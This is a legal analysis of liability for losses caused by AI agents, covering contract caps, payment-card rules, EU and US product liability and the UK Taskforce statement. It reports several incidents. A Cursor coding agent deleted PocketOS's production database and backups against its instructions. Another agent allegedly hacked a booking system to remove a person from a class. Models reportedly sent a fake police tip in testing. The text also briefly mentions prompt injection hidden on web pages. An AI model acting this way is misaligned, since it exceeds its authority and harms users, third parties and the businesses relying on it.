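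Reasonable care allows for some mistakes, and a campaign is not a breach merely because it fails to sell anything. The client also has to prove its case, and AGENCY holds most of the evidence. The client can see the invoice and the advertisements, but it needs AGENCY's logs to find out whether the agent opened Thursday's email.

### Disclaimers and liability caps

A client who proves a breach may still recover little if AGENCY's terms limit what it owes. A supplier can use a disclaimer to deny that it promised anything about the quality of its service, or a liability cap to limit the amount it owes if it is liable.

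In its December 2024 terms for individual users in the United States, OpenAI provided its services "as is" and told users not to treat the output as their only source of factual information. It limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months.

Companies accept a separate contract, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, "by signing up to use the Services". If AGENCY's agent ran on an OpenAI model, that contract would be between OpenAI and AGENCY, and AGENCY's client would generally have no rights under it.

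Suppose AGENCY's terms cap its liability at the fees the client paid in the past 12 months. The client paid $500 a month, or $6,000, so it can recover at most $6,000 of its $50,000 and loses the other $44,000. A client who joined three months ago would have a cap of $1,500, although the agent could waste the same $50,000. The cap depends on the fees, not on how much money the agent controls. AI may widen the gap between the cap and the possible loss, because an agency with no staff to pay can charge very little for handling a large budget.

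A cap based on "fees" limits the client's recovery to $6,000, but some clauses count everything the client has paid the supplier. This client also gave AGENCY $50,000 to spend, so under the broader wording it could argue for a cap of $56,000, which would cover the whole loss. AGENCY would reply that the $50,000 was the client's own money and only passed through AGENCY's account. Courts often read a truly ambiguous clause against the side that wrote it.

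Many contracts also exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. The wasted $50,000 should count as a direct loss, but the client would probably get nothing for the sales that a proper campaign would have brought in.

### When courts set a cap aside

American courts usually enforce liability caps in contracts between businesses, and the exceptions mostly depend on how badly the supplier behaved. New York's courts won't let a business rely on a cap if it was grossly negligent, which roughly means recklessly indifferent to the other side's rights. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury, but it left businesses free to limit what they owe for an ordinary breach of contract.

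One weekend of wasteful spending probably looks like ordinary carelessness. The client would have a much stronger case if AGENCY's agent had emptied another client's budget a month earlier and AGENCY had still not set a spending limit.

English law protects the client more. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that uses its own standard terms can limit its liability only if the limit is reasonable. In *St Albans v. International Computers*, a software error cost a council about £1.3 million, and the supplier relied on a cap of £100,000. In 1994 the trial judge found the cap unreasonable, partly because the supplier was a large company with £50 million of insurance. AGENCY's cap covers 12% of the client's loss, not much better than the roughly 8% in that case. But AGENCY may be a tiny company with no insurance, which would help it defend the cap.

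Consumers get more legal protection than businesses do. A British business can't exclude the duty of reasonable care and skill from a contract with a consumer, or stop the consumer from recovering at least the price of the service. Under EU law, unfair standard terms don't bind consumers. An American consumer who wants to escape a clause usually has to persuade a court that it is unconscionable. People at the bankers' symposium doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims against the providers of AI agents, given the legal costs and the arbitration clauses in most online terms.

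### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software for car rental firms. An AI coding agent deleted the company's database in about nine seconds. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) dates the deletion to 24 April. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding product, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The founder, Jer Crane, posted his account on X the next day as lifeof_jer, under the title *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent sent Railway, the company that hosted the data, a single command that deleted both the database and its volume-level backups. Crane blamed "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors". When asked to explain, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. That explanation may be unreliable, but the list suggests the agent had relevant rules in its instructions.

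PocketOS could argue that a customer who writes a rule against destructive commands expects the product to obey it. Cursor could answer that it never promised perfect obedience. It could also blame PocketOS for leaving the access token where the agent could find it, and Railway for not asking anyone to confirm the deletion. A court would probably find that more than one of these companies, possibly including PocketOS, could easily have prevented the loss.

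Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported 30 hours of disruption. Crane and Railway say the data has been restored. The remaining losses are mainly staff time and lost business, and suppliers' terms often exclude such losses.

PocketOS is also a supplier. If the rental firms have contracts only with PocketOS, they have to claim from it for their lost business, and blaming the agent would not be a defence. PocketOS could therefore owe its customers more than it can recover from Cursor and Railway, unless its own terms contain a similar cap.

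### When a personal AI agent buys the wrong thing

Suppose someone asks their AI agent to buy a monitor with a USB-C port for no more than $400, and the agent buys a $400 monitor without the port. The shop described the monitor accurately, delivered it on time and doesn't accept returns. Wagman calls this kind of purchase "authorized, delivered, and wrong". The example counts the full $400 as lost, although the buyer could resell the monitor.

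The monitor matches its description, so the buyer has no good claim against the shop. The buyer may instead claim that the payment was unauthorised.

### What counts as an unauthorised payment

Two sets of federal rules protect American consumers from unauthorised payments. Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's account. Someone who reports an unauthorised transfer within two days of discovering it loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for those who report it later but within 60 days, and after that there is no limit. Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, limits the loss to $50. Under both, the bank has to prove that the payment was authorised.

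Card networks go further and promise that cardholders will pay nothing for unauthorised payments, subject to conditions. The issuer generally refunds the cardholder first and may then pass the loss to the merchant's acquirer, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains.

All this protection applies only to "unauthorised" transfers. Under Regulation E, these are transfers that someone other than the consumer made without actual authority and that gave the consumer no benefit. But if the consumer gave that person the card or login details, the bank can treat any transfer the person makes with them as authorised, even one the consumer never wanted, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

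Goodwin applies this exception to AI agents. In *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, another law firm, FBT Gibbons, considers an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. The firm concludes that the consumer probably authorised the payment by giving the agent access and a general task.

Regulation Z treats a credit card payment as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. The buyer told the agent to buy a monitor for up to $400, and it did. The shop had no way to know about the USB-C port, so even if the agent went beyond its actual authority, apparent authority would probably cover the purchase.

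The law is less certain than this suggests. Goodwin calls the question between customers and their banks "largely settled", but the Consumer Bankers Association thinks it is unclear, at best, whether letting an AI agent make purchases gives it authority as Regulation Z defines it. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) notes that regulators have not yet applied either definition to AI agents.

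One reason for doubt is that both regulations refer to a "person", and software isn't one. That wording probably doesn't help the buyer, because the bank has a good argument on either reading. If the AI agent is only a tool, the buyer made the payment and no other person was involved. If the relevant person is the company that provides the agent, the buyer gave that company the card details.

The buyer has a stronger case if the agent did something unrelated to its task. If a buyer asked for a monitor and the agent sent a stranger a $400 gift card, the buyer can argue that the agent had no authority to do that. Regulation E's exception also doesn't apply when a criminal obtains the card details by fraud. It isn't clear whether that includes a criminal who hides instructions for the agent on a web page, since the criminal may never see the card details.

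Goodwin expects credit card users who are unhappy with an agent's choice to dispute the charge, claiming that they didn't accept the goods or that the seller didn't deliver them as agreed. The claim over the monitor should fail because the shop delivered what the agent ordered.

But the shop might lose anyway. Sellers usually defend a dispute with records of the buyer's device and browsing, and Chargeflow explains that when an agent places the order, those records are missing or belong to the agent's platform. Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent orders running shoes and, 42 days later, the card issuer sides with the cardholder even though the shoes arrived on time. Evidora is a vendor writing for worried merchants, but the case is plausible, and in it an honest shop would bear the loss.

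Businesses get less protection from their banks than consumers do. Regulation E covers only consumers' accounts. A bank can generally hold a business to a wire transfer or commercial payment order, even an unauthorised one, if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.

### Visa's rule on AI agents

Visa's rules go further than the regulations. According to Chargeflow, rule 4.1.23.10 in the 24 October 2026 edition makes the cardholder responsible for anything a registered agent provider does, as if the cardholder had made the payment. The same part of the rulebook requires the provider to check the cardholder's identity and consent, buy only within the criteria the cardholder set, and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days.

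Visa's rule can bind cardholders only through their agreement with the issuer or the agent provider, because they don't sign Visa's rulebook. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* lists a "cardholder responsibility acknowledgment" among Visa's requirements, which could serve as such an agreement. A card network also can't take away rights under federal law. If a payment was unauthorised under Regulation Z, the issuer can't charge the cardholder more than $50. The rule matters most where the agent had authority and used it badly, as with the monitor.

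An agent that ignored the USB-C requirement when it bought the monitor has arguably gone outside the cardholder's criteria, which would mean its provider broke Visa's rules, but the cardholder is still responsible for the purchase. Visa has not added a dispute procedure for agents, so a complaint about the monitor goes through the ordinary categories, and the issuer has to decide how much weight to give the rule. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes how merchants, issuers and agent platforms divide losses as largely unresolved once a dispute goes beyond plain fraud.

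Mastercard had no equivalent rule when FBT Gibbons compared the two networks in 2026. Its public transaction rules did not mention AI agents, although it ran separate programmes for them.

### American Express and ChatGPT Wallet

American Express announced Agent Purchase Protection in April 2026. According to Chargeflow, the scheme covers eligible cardholders when a registered AI agent gets a purchase wrong. It applies only if the cardholder had approved the agent and the agent had sent American Express a signed record of what the cardholder intended to buy.

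The scheme seems meant for mistakes like the wrong monitor. But the outcome may depend on whether the record includes the USB-C port, which would make the mistake obvious. If it lists only "monitor, up to $400", the purchase matches the record and shows no mistake. American Express hasn't said whether it will bear the cost itself or take the money back from the shop. It can offer this cover more easily than Visa or Mastercard could, because it doesn't need thousands of separate banks to agree.

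OpenAI relies on the user's approval instead. It launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026 for American subscribers to its Pro plan. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) promises a security check for every purchase. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), the user sees the items, total and card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan, which also creates a record of the approval. Under the wallet's terms, as Chargeflow reports them, the approval covers only the merchant, items, amount and delivery details on the screen, and the wallet requests approval again if an important detail changes. OpenAI is not the seller, and it doesn't decide or pay for refunds and chargebacks unless the law requires it to.

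A buyer who approves the wrong monitor has authorised the payment and can hardly claim otherwise. The approval screen gives the buyer a chance to catch the error, but a product name may not mention ports, and people tend to approve routine requests quickly. The buyer keeps the card's usual protection for defective goods, but it doesn't help here because the monitor works.

Wagman expects the approval step to disappear, because an agent that needs consent for every purchase only speeds up checkout. Without that step, the buyer and the provider would have to argue about what the original instruction meant.

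### The United Kingdom and the European Union

British payment law also depends on consent. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A buyer who gave an AI agent standing permission to spend would have trouble arguing that the payment for the monitor was unauthorised. Chargeflow (2026) finds no law in force in the UK, the EU or the United States that deals specifically with AI agents' purchases. A Treasury consultation on agentic payments won't change who bears a loss unless it leads to new legislation.

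Sales law is more useful to this buyer. British and EU consumers can cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The buyer can return the monitor and recover the $400, perhaps less the return postage, even if the shop's policy forbids returns. The right doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms for fixed dates, so it wouldn't help the family in Wagman's example, whose agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend.

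The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act in November 2026 that would regulate AI agents that make contracts for consumers. According to Chargeflow, when consumers first use an agent, they would choose whether to confirm every contract, only those within limits they set (such as a maximum price), or none. A provider with a financial interest in a deal would have to disclose that interest and get the consumer's confirmation. The proposal doesn't settle who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing.

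### Who bears the $400

The table assumes that the shop did nothing wrong and that each bank applies the rules as written.

| Rule or product | Who bears the $400 | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation E (debit card) | The buyer, who gave the agent access | If the payment was unauthorised and the buyer reported it within two days, the buyer bears $50 and the bank $350 |
| Regulation Z (credit card) | The buyer, if the agent had authority | If it had none, the buyer bears at most $50 and the issuer the rest, which it may recover from the shop's acquirer |
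| Visa's October 2026 rule | The buyer | The issuer accepts a dispute anyway, and the shop bears the $400 |
| American Express's agent cover | American Express or the shop, if the buyer qualifies | A vague record of the buyer's instructions could leave the loss with the buyer |
| ChatGPT Wallet | The buyer, who approved the monitor | The shop charged for something other than what the buyer approved |
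| UK law | The buyer under the payment rules, but the shop must refund a buyer who cancels in time | The buyer misses the 14-day deadline |

None of the card protections apply if the agent pays in stablecoins. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets an AI agent receive a payment request and pay it instantly with no human involved. The Consumer Bankers Association worries that agents looking for lower prices will choose such systems. A buyer who wants to keep the card protections can tell the agent to pay only by card.

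A buyer left with the loss can still bring a claim against the company that provided the agent. Goodwin notes that following the card networks' rules doesn't protect a provider from a claim that its agent exceeded the user's instructions, and that each case will depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. "USB-C port, no more than $400" is a clear instruction, so this buyer has a decent case. A cap like the one in OpenAI's 2024 terms would still limit how much the buyer could recover. Someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 of the $400, and someone who used the agent for free at most $100.

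## When the company that built the AI can be made to pay

SHOP owes its buyers $120,000 but has only $55,000, and AGENCY's client may get only $6,000 of the $50,000 it lost. In both cases the developer of the AI model probably has far more money than the operator, but the buyers and the client have no contract with the developer, so they need a claim that doesn't require one. Product liability is the obvious candidate because it has long made manufacturers pay people they never dealt with. But it covers injuries and property damage much better than purely financial losses, which are the usual harm from AI-run businesses.

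### How product liability works

Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm that its defective product causes, often without proof that it was careless. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one unit, like a hidden crack in a mug. A design defect makes every unit dangerous. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk they wouldn't notice themselves.

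The injured person must prove that the defendant supplied a product, that it was defective when it left the defendant's control, and that the defect caused the harm. For a design defect, many states also require proof of a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that the manufacturer could have sold at an acceptable cost.

Complaints about AI agents nearly always concern design or warnings. If a model sometimes makes up an answer, every copy of it does the same, so the fault isn't in one copy. SHOP's buyers could easily describe a better design, such as an agent that checks the adapter manufacturer's list and gives no answer if the laptop isn't on it.

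It is less clear that an AI agent is a product. The American Law Institute's summary of product liability law defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". It also includes other things, such as electricity, if people distribute and use them in a similar way. Courts have mostly refused to treat words and ideas as products. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), cited decisions that rejected product liability claims over Dungeons & Dragons books and violent video games. People buy and run an AI agent like a tool, but SHOP's buyers lost their money because of a sentence.

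### The EU's new directive

The European Union has settled part of this by legislation. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) counts software as a product, including AI systems that users reach over the internet. It treats an AI system's provider as a manufacturer, along with any company that develops a product for its own use. An operator that builds its own agent on a bought model would therefore probably count as a manufacturer, and the model's developer as the maker of a component. If both are liable, the injured person can collect full compensation from either. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

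The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*, 2024). Older products remain under a 1985 directive that never mentioned software. An AI agent launched in November 2026 therefore starts under the old rules. It moves to the new ones if an update or its continued learning changes it substantially, because the new directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one.

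A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after sale, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour stays liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This has much the same effect as California's AB 316, which bars the autonomy defence. A manufacturer has a defence if the most advanced knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has removed that defence. A developer could hardly use it for made-up answers, which are well known in the industry.

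#### Proving the defect

Suppose a laptop's owner tells a personal AI agent to free up space, and it deletes twenty years of family photographs. A recovery firm charges the owner €900. The owner has to prove that the agent was defective, that there was damage and that the defect caused it, but doesn't know how the agent works.

Under the directive, once the owner has shown that the claim is plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. The developer may also have to compile new documents from its records. If it doesn't disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective.

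The court also presumes a defect if the agent didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the owner only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The owner doesn't have to explain how the AI works internally to establish that difficulty. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

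A liability cap in the agent's terms would not protect the developer, because the directive does not allow contracts to limit liability to the injured person. A long list of warnings would not make a defective agent safe either. The court could reduce the award if the owner's carelessness contributed to the loss. An owner who could restore the photographs from a free backup might have no loss to claim.

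#### Why SHOP's buyers fall outside it

Article 6 of the directive limits compensation to three types of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work

SHOP's buyers have suffered none of these kinds of damage. Nobody is hurt, their laptops still work, and the adapters would work with a different laptop. Each buyer has only lost the $60 they spent on an adapter they can't use. The directive covers "all material losses", but only those that result from damage on the list, such as wages lost after an injury. Under its introductory text, pure economic loss should not by itself trigger liability.

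The buyers would face two other problems even if lost money counted. Under the directive, a product is defective if it is unsafe, not if it is unfit for use, and wrong advice about a plug isn't normally unsafe. The directive's introductory text also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the meaning of "product". A developer would argue that the agent's answer is information. The buyers would reply that their complaint is about the system that produced the answer. That seems the better argument, but no court has yet ruled on it under the new directive.

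If the adapter instead delivers the wrong voltage and destroys a laptop, the buyer could claim the laptop's value, unless they used it only for work. They probably couldn't claim the $60.

### The American rule on financial loss

American judges have reached a similar result without a statute. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies that had chartered four supertankers sued the turbine manufacturer for repair costs and lost income after the ships' turbines failed, damaging only themselves. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no duty in tort to prevent a product from damaging itself. A buyer who wants protection against a bad product can bargain for a warranty.

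Courts also worry about the number of possible claimants. When a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, nearby businesses lost customers and sued the gas company. California's Supreme Court rejected their negligence claims in 2019, partly because it saw no sensible way to limit claims once it allowed recovery for lost income alone. An error in a widely used AI model raises the same problem, since it could cause small losses for customers of thousands of businesses at once.

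The economic loss rule varies by state. Florida's Supreme Court limited it to product liability in 2013, but someone suing for negligence there still has to show that the developer had a duty to protect them from financial loss. Most states allow claims for fraud and for damage to property other than the product. A few exceptions depend on the relationship between the parties, such as when a lawyer makes a mistake in a will and the intended heir loses the inheritance.

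Negligent misstatement looks like the most promising exception for claims against the company that built the AI. A business that carelessly supplies false information to guide other people's transactions can be liable for their financial losses. In *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), a seller of beans hired public weighers, who certified too high a weight. New York's highest court let the buyer recover the overpayment from the weighers, despite having no contract with them, because they knew the buyer would rely on the certificate. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), the same court refused to hold careless auditors liable in negligence to a lender they hadn't known about.

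The developer of SHOP's model is much more like the auditors. It doesn't know who SHOP's buyers are or what they are asking, and it never offered them advice in its own name. A company that ran a public adapter checker under its own brand would look more like the weighers. Even then, some courts would object that the rule protects business transactions, not a consumer's purchase of a $60 plug.

The table compares the two systems for several kinds of loss.

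| Loss | EU directive | American tort law |
|---|---|---|
| $60 spent on a useless adapter | No claim | Usually no claim against the developer |
| Adapter destroys a laptop used for both work and home | Claim for the laptop | Possible, if the agent is a product or the developer was careless |
| Personal agent deletes family photographs | Claim for recovery costs | Uncertain, because courts disagree on whether data is property |
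| AGENCY's client loses $50,000 | No claim, because the loss is purely financial | Usually no claim against the developer |
| Coding agent deletes PocketOS's database | No claim, because only human beings can claim | Mostly a matter for PocketOS's contracts |

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading American case on AI as a product concerns the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who spent months talking to chatbots on the Character A.I. app. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after one had urged him to "come home". His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

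The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was a service and that its output was protected speech. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed. The court held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. It treated missing age checks and the programming of chatbots with human mannerisms as alleged design defects. The judge also declined, for the time being, to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

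Under that distinction, someone harmed by an AI-run business would have to complain about the agent's design rather than the content of its answers. They could claim that the developer built a sales agent with no way to check an answer against the specifications, but not merely that the agent gave them a wrong answer. A skilled lawyer can turn nearly any wrong answer into a design complaint, so the distinction may not last long, and a later court could easily decide that the content was the real problem.

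The ruling on Google matters to companies that supply a model for others to build on. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in building it into a product that became defective as a result. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app's design and supplied computing services the app needed to run. The judge thought this was enough for the claim to continue. Collaboration alone may not be enough, and the judge contrasted Garcia's claim with a case in which a company had designed car seats together with the carmaker. On that reasoning, a developer that sells the same model to everyone is less likely to be liable than one whose engineers help an operator set up its agent.

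Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) takes *Garcia* as confirmation that courts are extending to AI the approach they had developed for social media. But one trial judge's preliminary order, which binds no other court, is weak support for that conclusion. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court will review the order soon. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the agreement in principle covered several families' lawsuits and that the filings contained no admission of liability.

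SHOP's buyers could not have used *Garcia* anyway, because the case involved a death and they have lost only money.

### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* offers another possible basis for holding the supplier liable. Employers use Workday's software to screen job applicants, and Derek Mobley claims that it discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday was not his prospective employer, and the court found that it wasn't an employment agency either, because there was no support for the idea that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' legal agent, because they had plausibly handed over their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026).

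The court reached that conclusion in July 2024. In May 2025 it conditionally certified the age discrimination claims, which allows other applicants to join. Workday had objected that its tools affected applicants differently at different employers. The judge thought the alleged use of one recommendation system to score and rank applicants counted as a common policy, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). HR Dive reports that Workday has also argued that the federal age law doesn't protect job applicants from practices that appear neutral but disproportionately harm older people.

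In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims under California law, finding that Workday's headquarters in the state was a sufficient connection (Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). As of that ruling, no court had found that the software discriminated.

If an operator hands all its customer service to a product like Pion, Andon Labs's agent for running companies, a customer could argue by analogy with *Mobley* that Andon Labs had become the operator's legal agent, and legal agents are liable for their own torts. The analogy is limited because the federal discrimination statutes expressly define "employer" to include an employer's agents, which gave the plaintiff in *Mobley* a claim that didn't depend on tort law. A customer who lost money would need a consumer statute that similarly covers a business's agents, or would have to prove negligent misstatement.

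### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

English courts have decided few cases on harm from AI, so a group of lawyers has tried to work out how they would rule. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. It isn't binding, but Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* notes that courts have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier work on cryptoassets.

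The Taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous" and concludes that it has no legal personality, so a claimant has to sue a person or company. Contracts will usually determine which one. Without a contract, the claimant mostly has to rely on negligence.

#### Vicarious liability

Vicarious liability makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs. The Taskforce thinks it can't apply to an AI tool because, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains, the wrongdoer has to be a person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

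A customer who gets wrong advice from software therefore has to find a careless human decision behind it, as under the American instrument approach. When a chatbot makes a false statement, the Taskforce would look for that decision in how people designed, tested and deployed the system, not in the statement itself.

The customer has some help with attribution, because the Taskforce thinks a court would probably treat what a chatbot says on a business's website as said by or on behalf of the business. Someone who only passes on text, labels it as AI output and takes no view on whether it is true probably isn't responsible for its accuracy. To be liable for deceit, the business must have known enough about what the AI would say and intended people to act on it, or have been reckless about whether it was true.

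#### Autonomy and the developer

The Taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm caused by an AI's autonomous behaviour, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much depends on what the AI can do, how autonomous it is, and how closely someone supervised it or should have supervised it.

Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* takes this to mean that developers are more likely to be liable the more their systems do without human input. This makes sense, because when a person reviews each answer, a court can blame the reviewer for missing the error. If the developer sells an agent for use without a reviewer, the developer has made more of the decisions that led to the error, including how to test the agent and what limits to build in. But the Taskforce's words also apply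 to deployers, and a court could find an operator at fault for choosing to run a shop without supervision. More autonomy therefore strengthens the claimant's case against the developer without necessarily weakening the case against the operator.

The Taskforce thinks a developer is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses its AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer should have used its power to prevent the misuse. The more general the AI's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the developer to be liable. SHOP isn't a bad actor, so this view wouldn't directly protect its developer. But the developer of a general-purpose model could still argue that it had no reason to think about adapters.

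A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* highlights the less expected conclusions that a developer who creates a "source of danger" could be liable, and that providing software updates could support the view that an application's developer has taken on a duty of care. Another is that a professional could be negligent for failing to use AI.

#### Financial loss in English law

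English law still limits claims for pure economic loss. Since *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964), a person who takes responsibility for a statement can owe damages to someone who relies on it and loses money. In that case, an advertising agency relied on a bank's reference about a client, but lost its claim because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility". A developer's disclaimer could have the same effect if the person relying on the AI had notice of it.

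Strict liability doesn't fill the gap, because British product liability law covers only death, injury and damage to private property, and mostly requires a tangible product. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) notes that the Law Commission is reviewing the law. For now, the Taskforce's confidence that English law can cope is more convincing when a robot breaks someone's arm than when an online shop gives bad advice.

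### When the operator asks the developer to repay

An operator that has refunded its customers may want the money back from the developer. Suppose SHOP's owner puts in enough cash to refund all 2,000 buyers, then discovers that the model ignored a correct compatibility list. SHOP has a reasonable complaint against the developer and two main ways to pursue it.

SHOP could sue the developer for breach of contract, but the developer's terms probably leave little to recover. If SHOP pays $400 a month for the model and the contract caps liability at a year's fees, it gets at most $4,800, or 4% of the $120,000. A clause excluding indirect losses could reduce that to nothing, since the developer would argue that refunds to SHOP's customers are an indirect loss. The terms may also disclaim any promise that the output is accurate, in which case SHOP has no breach to prove. Big developers offer business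 customers some indemnities, meaning promises to cover certain claims, but these mostly concern copyright. Operators often have to indemnify the developer for claims arising from their own use of the model.

SHOP's other option is contribution, a right to recover part of a payment from someone else who was liable for the same harm. The economic-loss rule is again an obstacle. If the buyers couldn't have sued the developer, the developer wasn't liable to them, and SHOP generally can't recover a share from it. The claim is stronger when an adapter burns down a house, because both companies may then be liable to the homeowner.

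The operator's own fault can also reduce the damages it recovers. The Taskforce gives the example of an operator that fails to step in when errors first appear. If an English court would have awarded SHOP $120,000 but put 60% of the blame on SHOP for ignoring complaints, SHOP would get $48,000, before any cap.

Under the EU directive, a company that has compensated an injured person can claim under national law against others liable for the same damage. A manufacturer that builds software into its product can waive that right against a small software company. The directive doesn't expressly allow or forbid the same waiver for a large developer, so national contract law will probably decide. The waiver can't reduce what the injured person receives.

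In *AI liability enters the real world*, Penningtons Manches Cooper expects contracts to remain the main way of dividing risk between developers, integrators and operators. A bank that deploys thousands of agents can negotiate a higher liability cap, but SHOP will have accepted the standard terms.

### Lawsuits or new rules in Washington

The Trump administration supports liability as an alternative to regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also prefers existing liability law to new rules. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing.

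Existing law usually doesn't make an AI's creators liable for purely financial losses. A lawsuit is a real threat to a developer when its chatbot contributes to a death. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* counts a dozen suits against OpenAI alleging wrongful death, mental distress and similar harms. But a developer whose model costs SHOP's buyers $120,000 has little to fear from those buyers. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, also warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and leave nobody legally liable. That may go too far for civil claims, since a hacking victim can still argue that the developer or operator was careless, but the victim would have to prove it.

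Two proposals pending in Congress as of October 2026 would change what a victim has to prove. Under a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a developer would be liable if it had not taken reasonable steps to restrict its models' ability to hack. This negligence rule would not cover bad product advice. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would impose strict liability, holding developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. It would help SHOP's buyers only if "harm" included lost money.

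### The case for and against developer liability

An operator like SHOP can't retrain its model, but the developer can, and a fix reaches every shop that uses the model. Axios points out that developers who might have to pay also have a reason to look for faults before release. Drexel University's Anat Lior thinks the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy the models should share it when their choices contributed to the harm. A developer with money could also cover the $65,000 that SHOP can't.

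But many errors start with the operator. If SHOP gave its agent an outdated compatibility list, even a perfect model would have repeated the mistake. A developer that had to pay no matter who caused the error would be insuring businesses it can't see. SHOP's errors cost buyers an average of $3 per order ($120,000 across 40,000 orders), which may well be more than SHOP pays per order for the model. If 10,000 shops using the same model each made SHOP's mistake, the developer would owe $1.2 billion. Unless it could tell careful shops from careless ones, it would have to charge the careful shops for the careless ones' mistakes.

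Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says American courts are unlikely under current law to impose strict liability on AI developers if they see the technology as socially useful. He thinks negligence liability can still push developers towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Lior adds that courts don't always need to examine how the model works. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone.

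It is harder to infer that the developer was at fault when several companies share control. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent for a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The person who lost the place had no contract with the agent's developer, and the fault could lie in the model, the product built on it, the booking system's security or the user's instructions. A developer that sells a finished agent for consumers to use without supervision has a weak argument for escaping responsibility in such a case, but the argument is much better for a developer that supplies a general-purpose model to a shop, which then writes the instructions and the product data.

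#### Open-weight models

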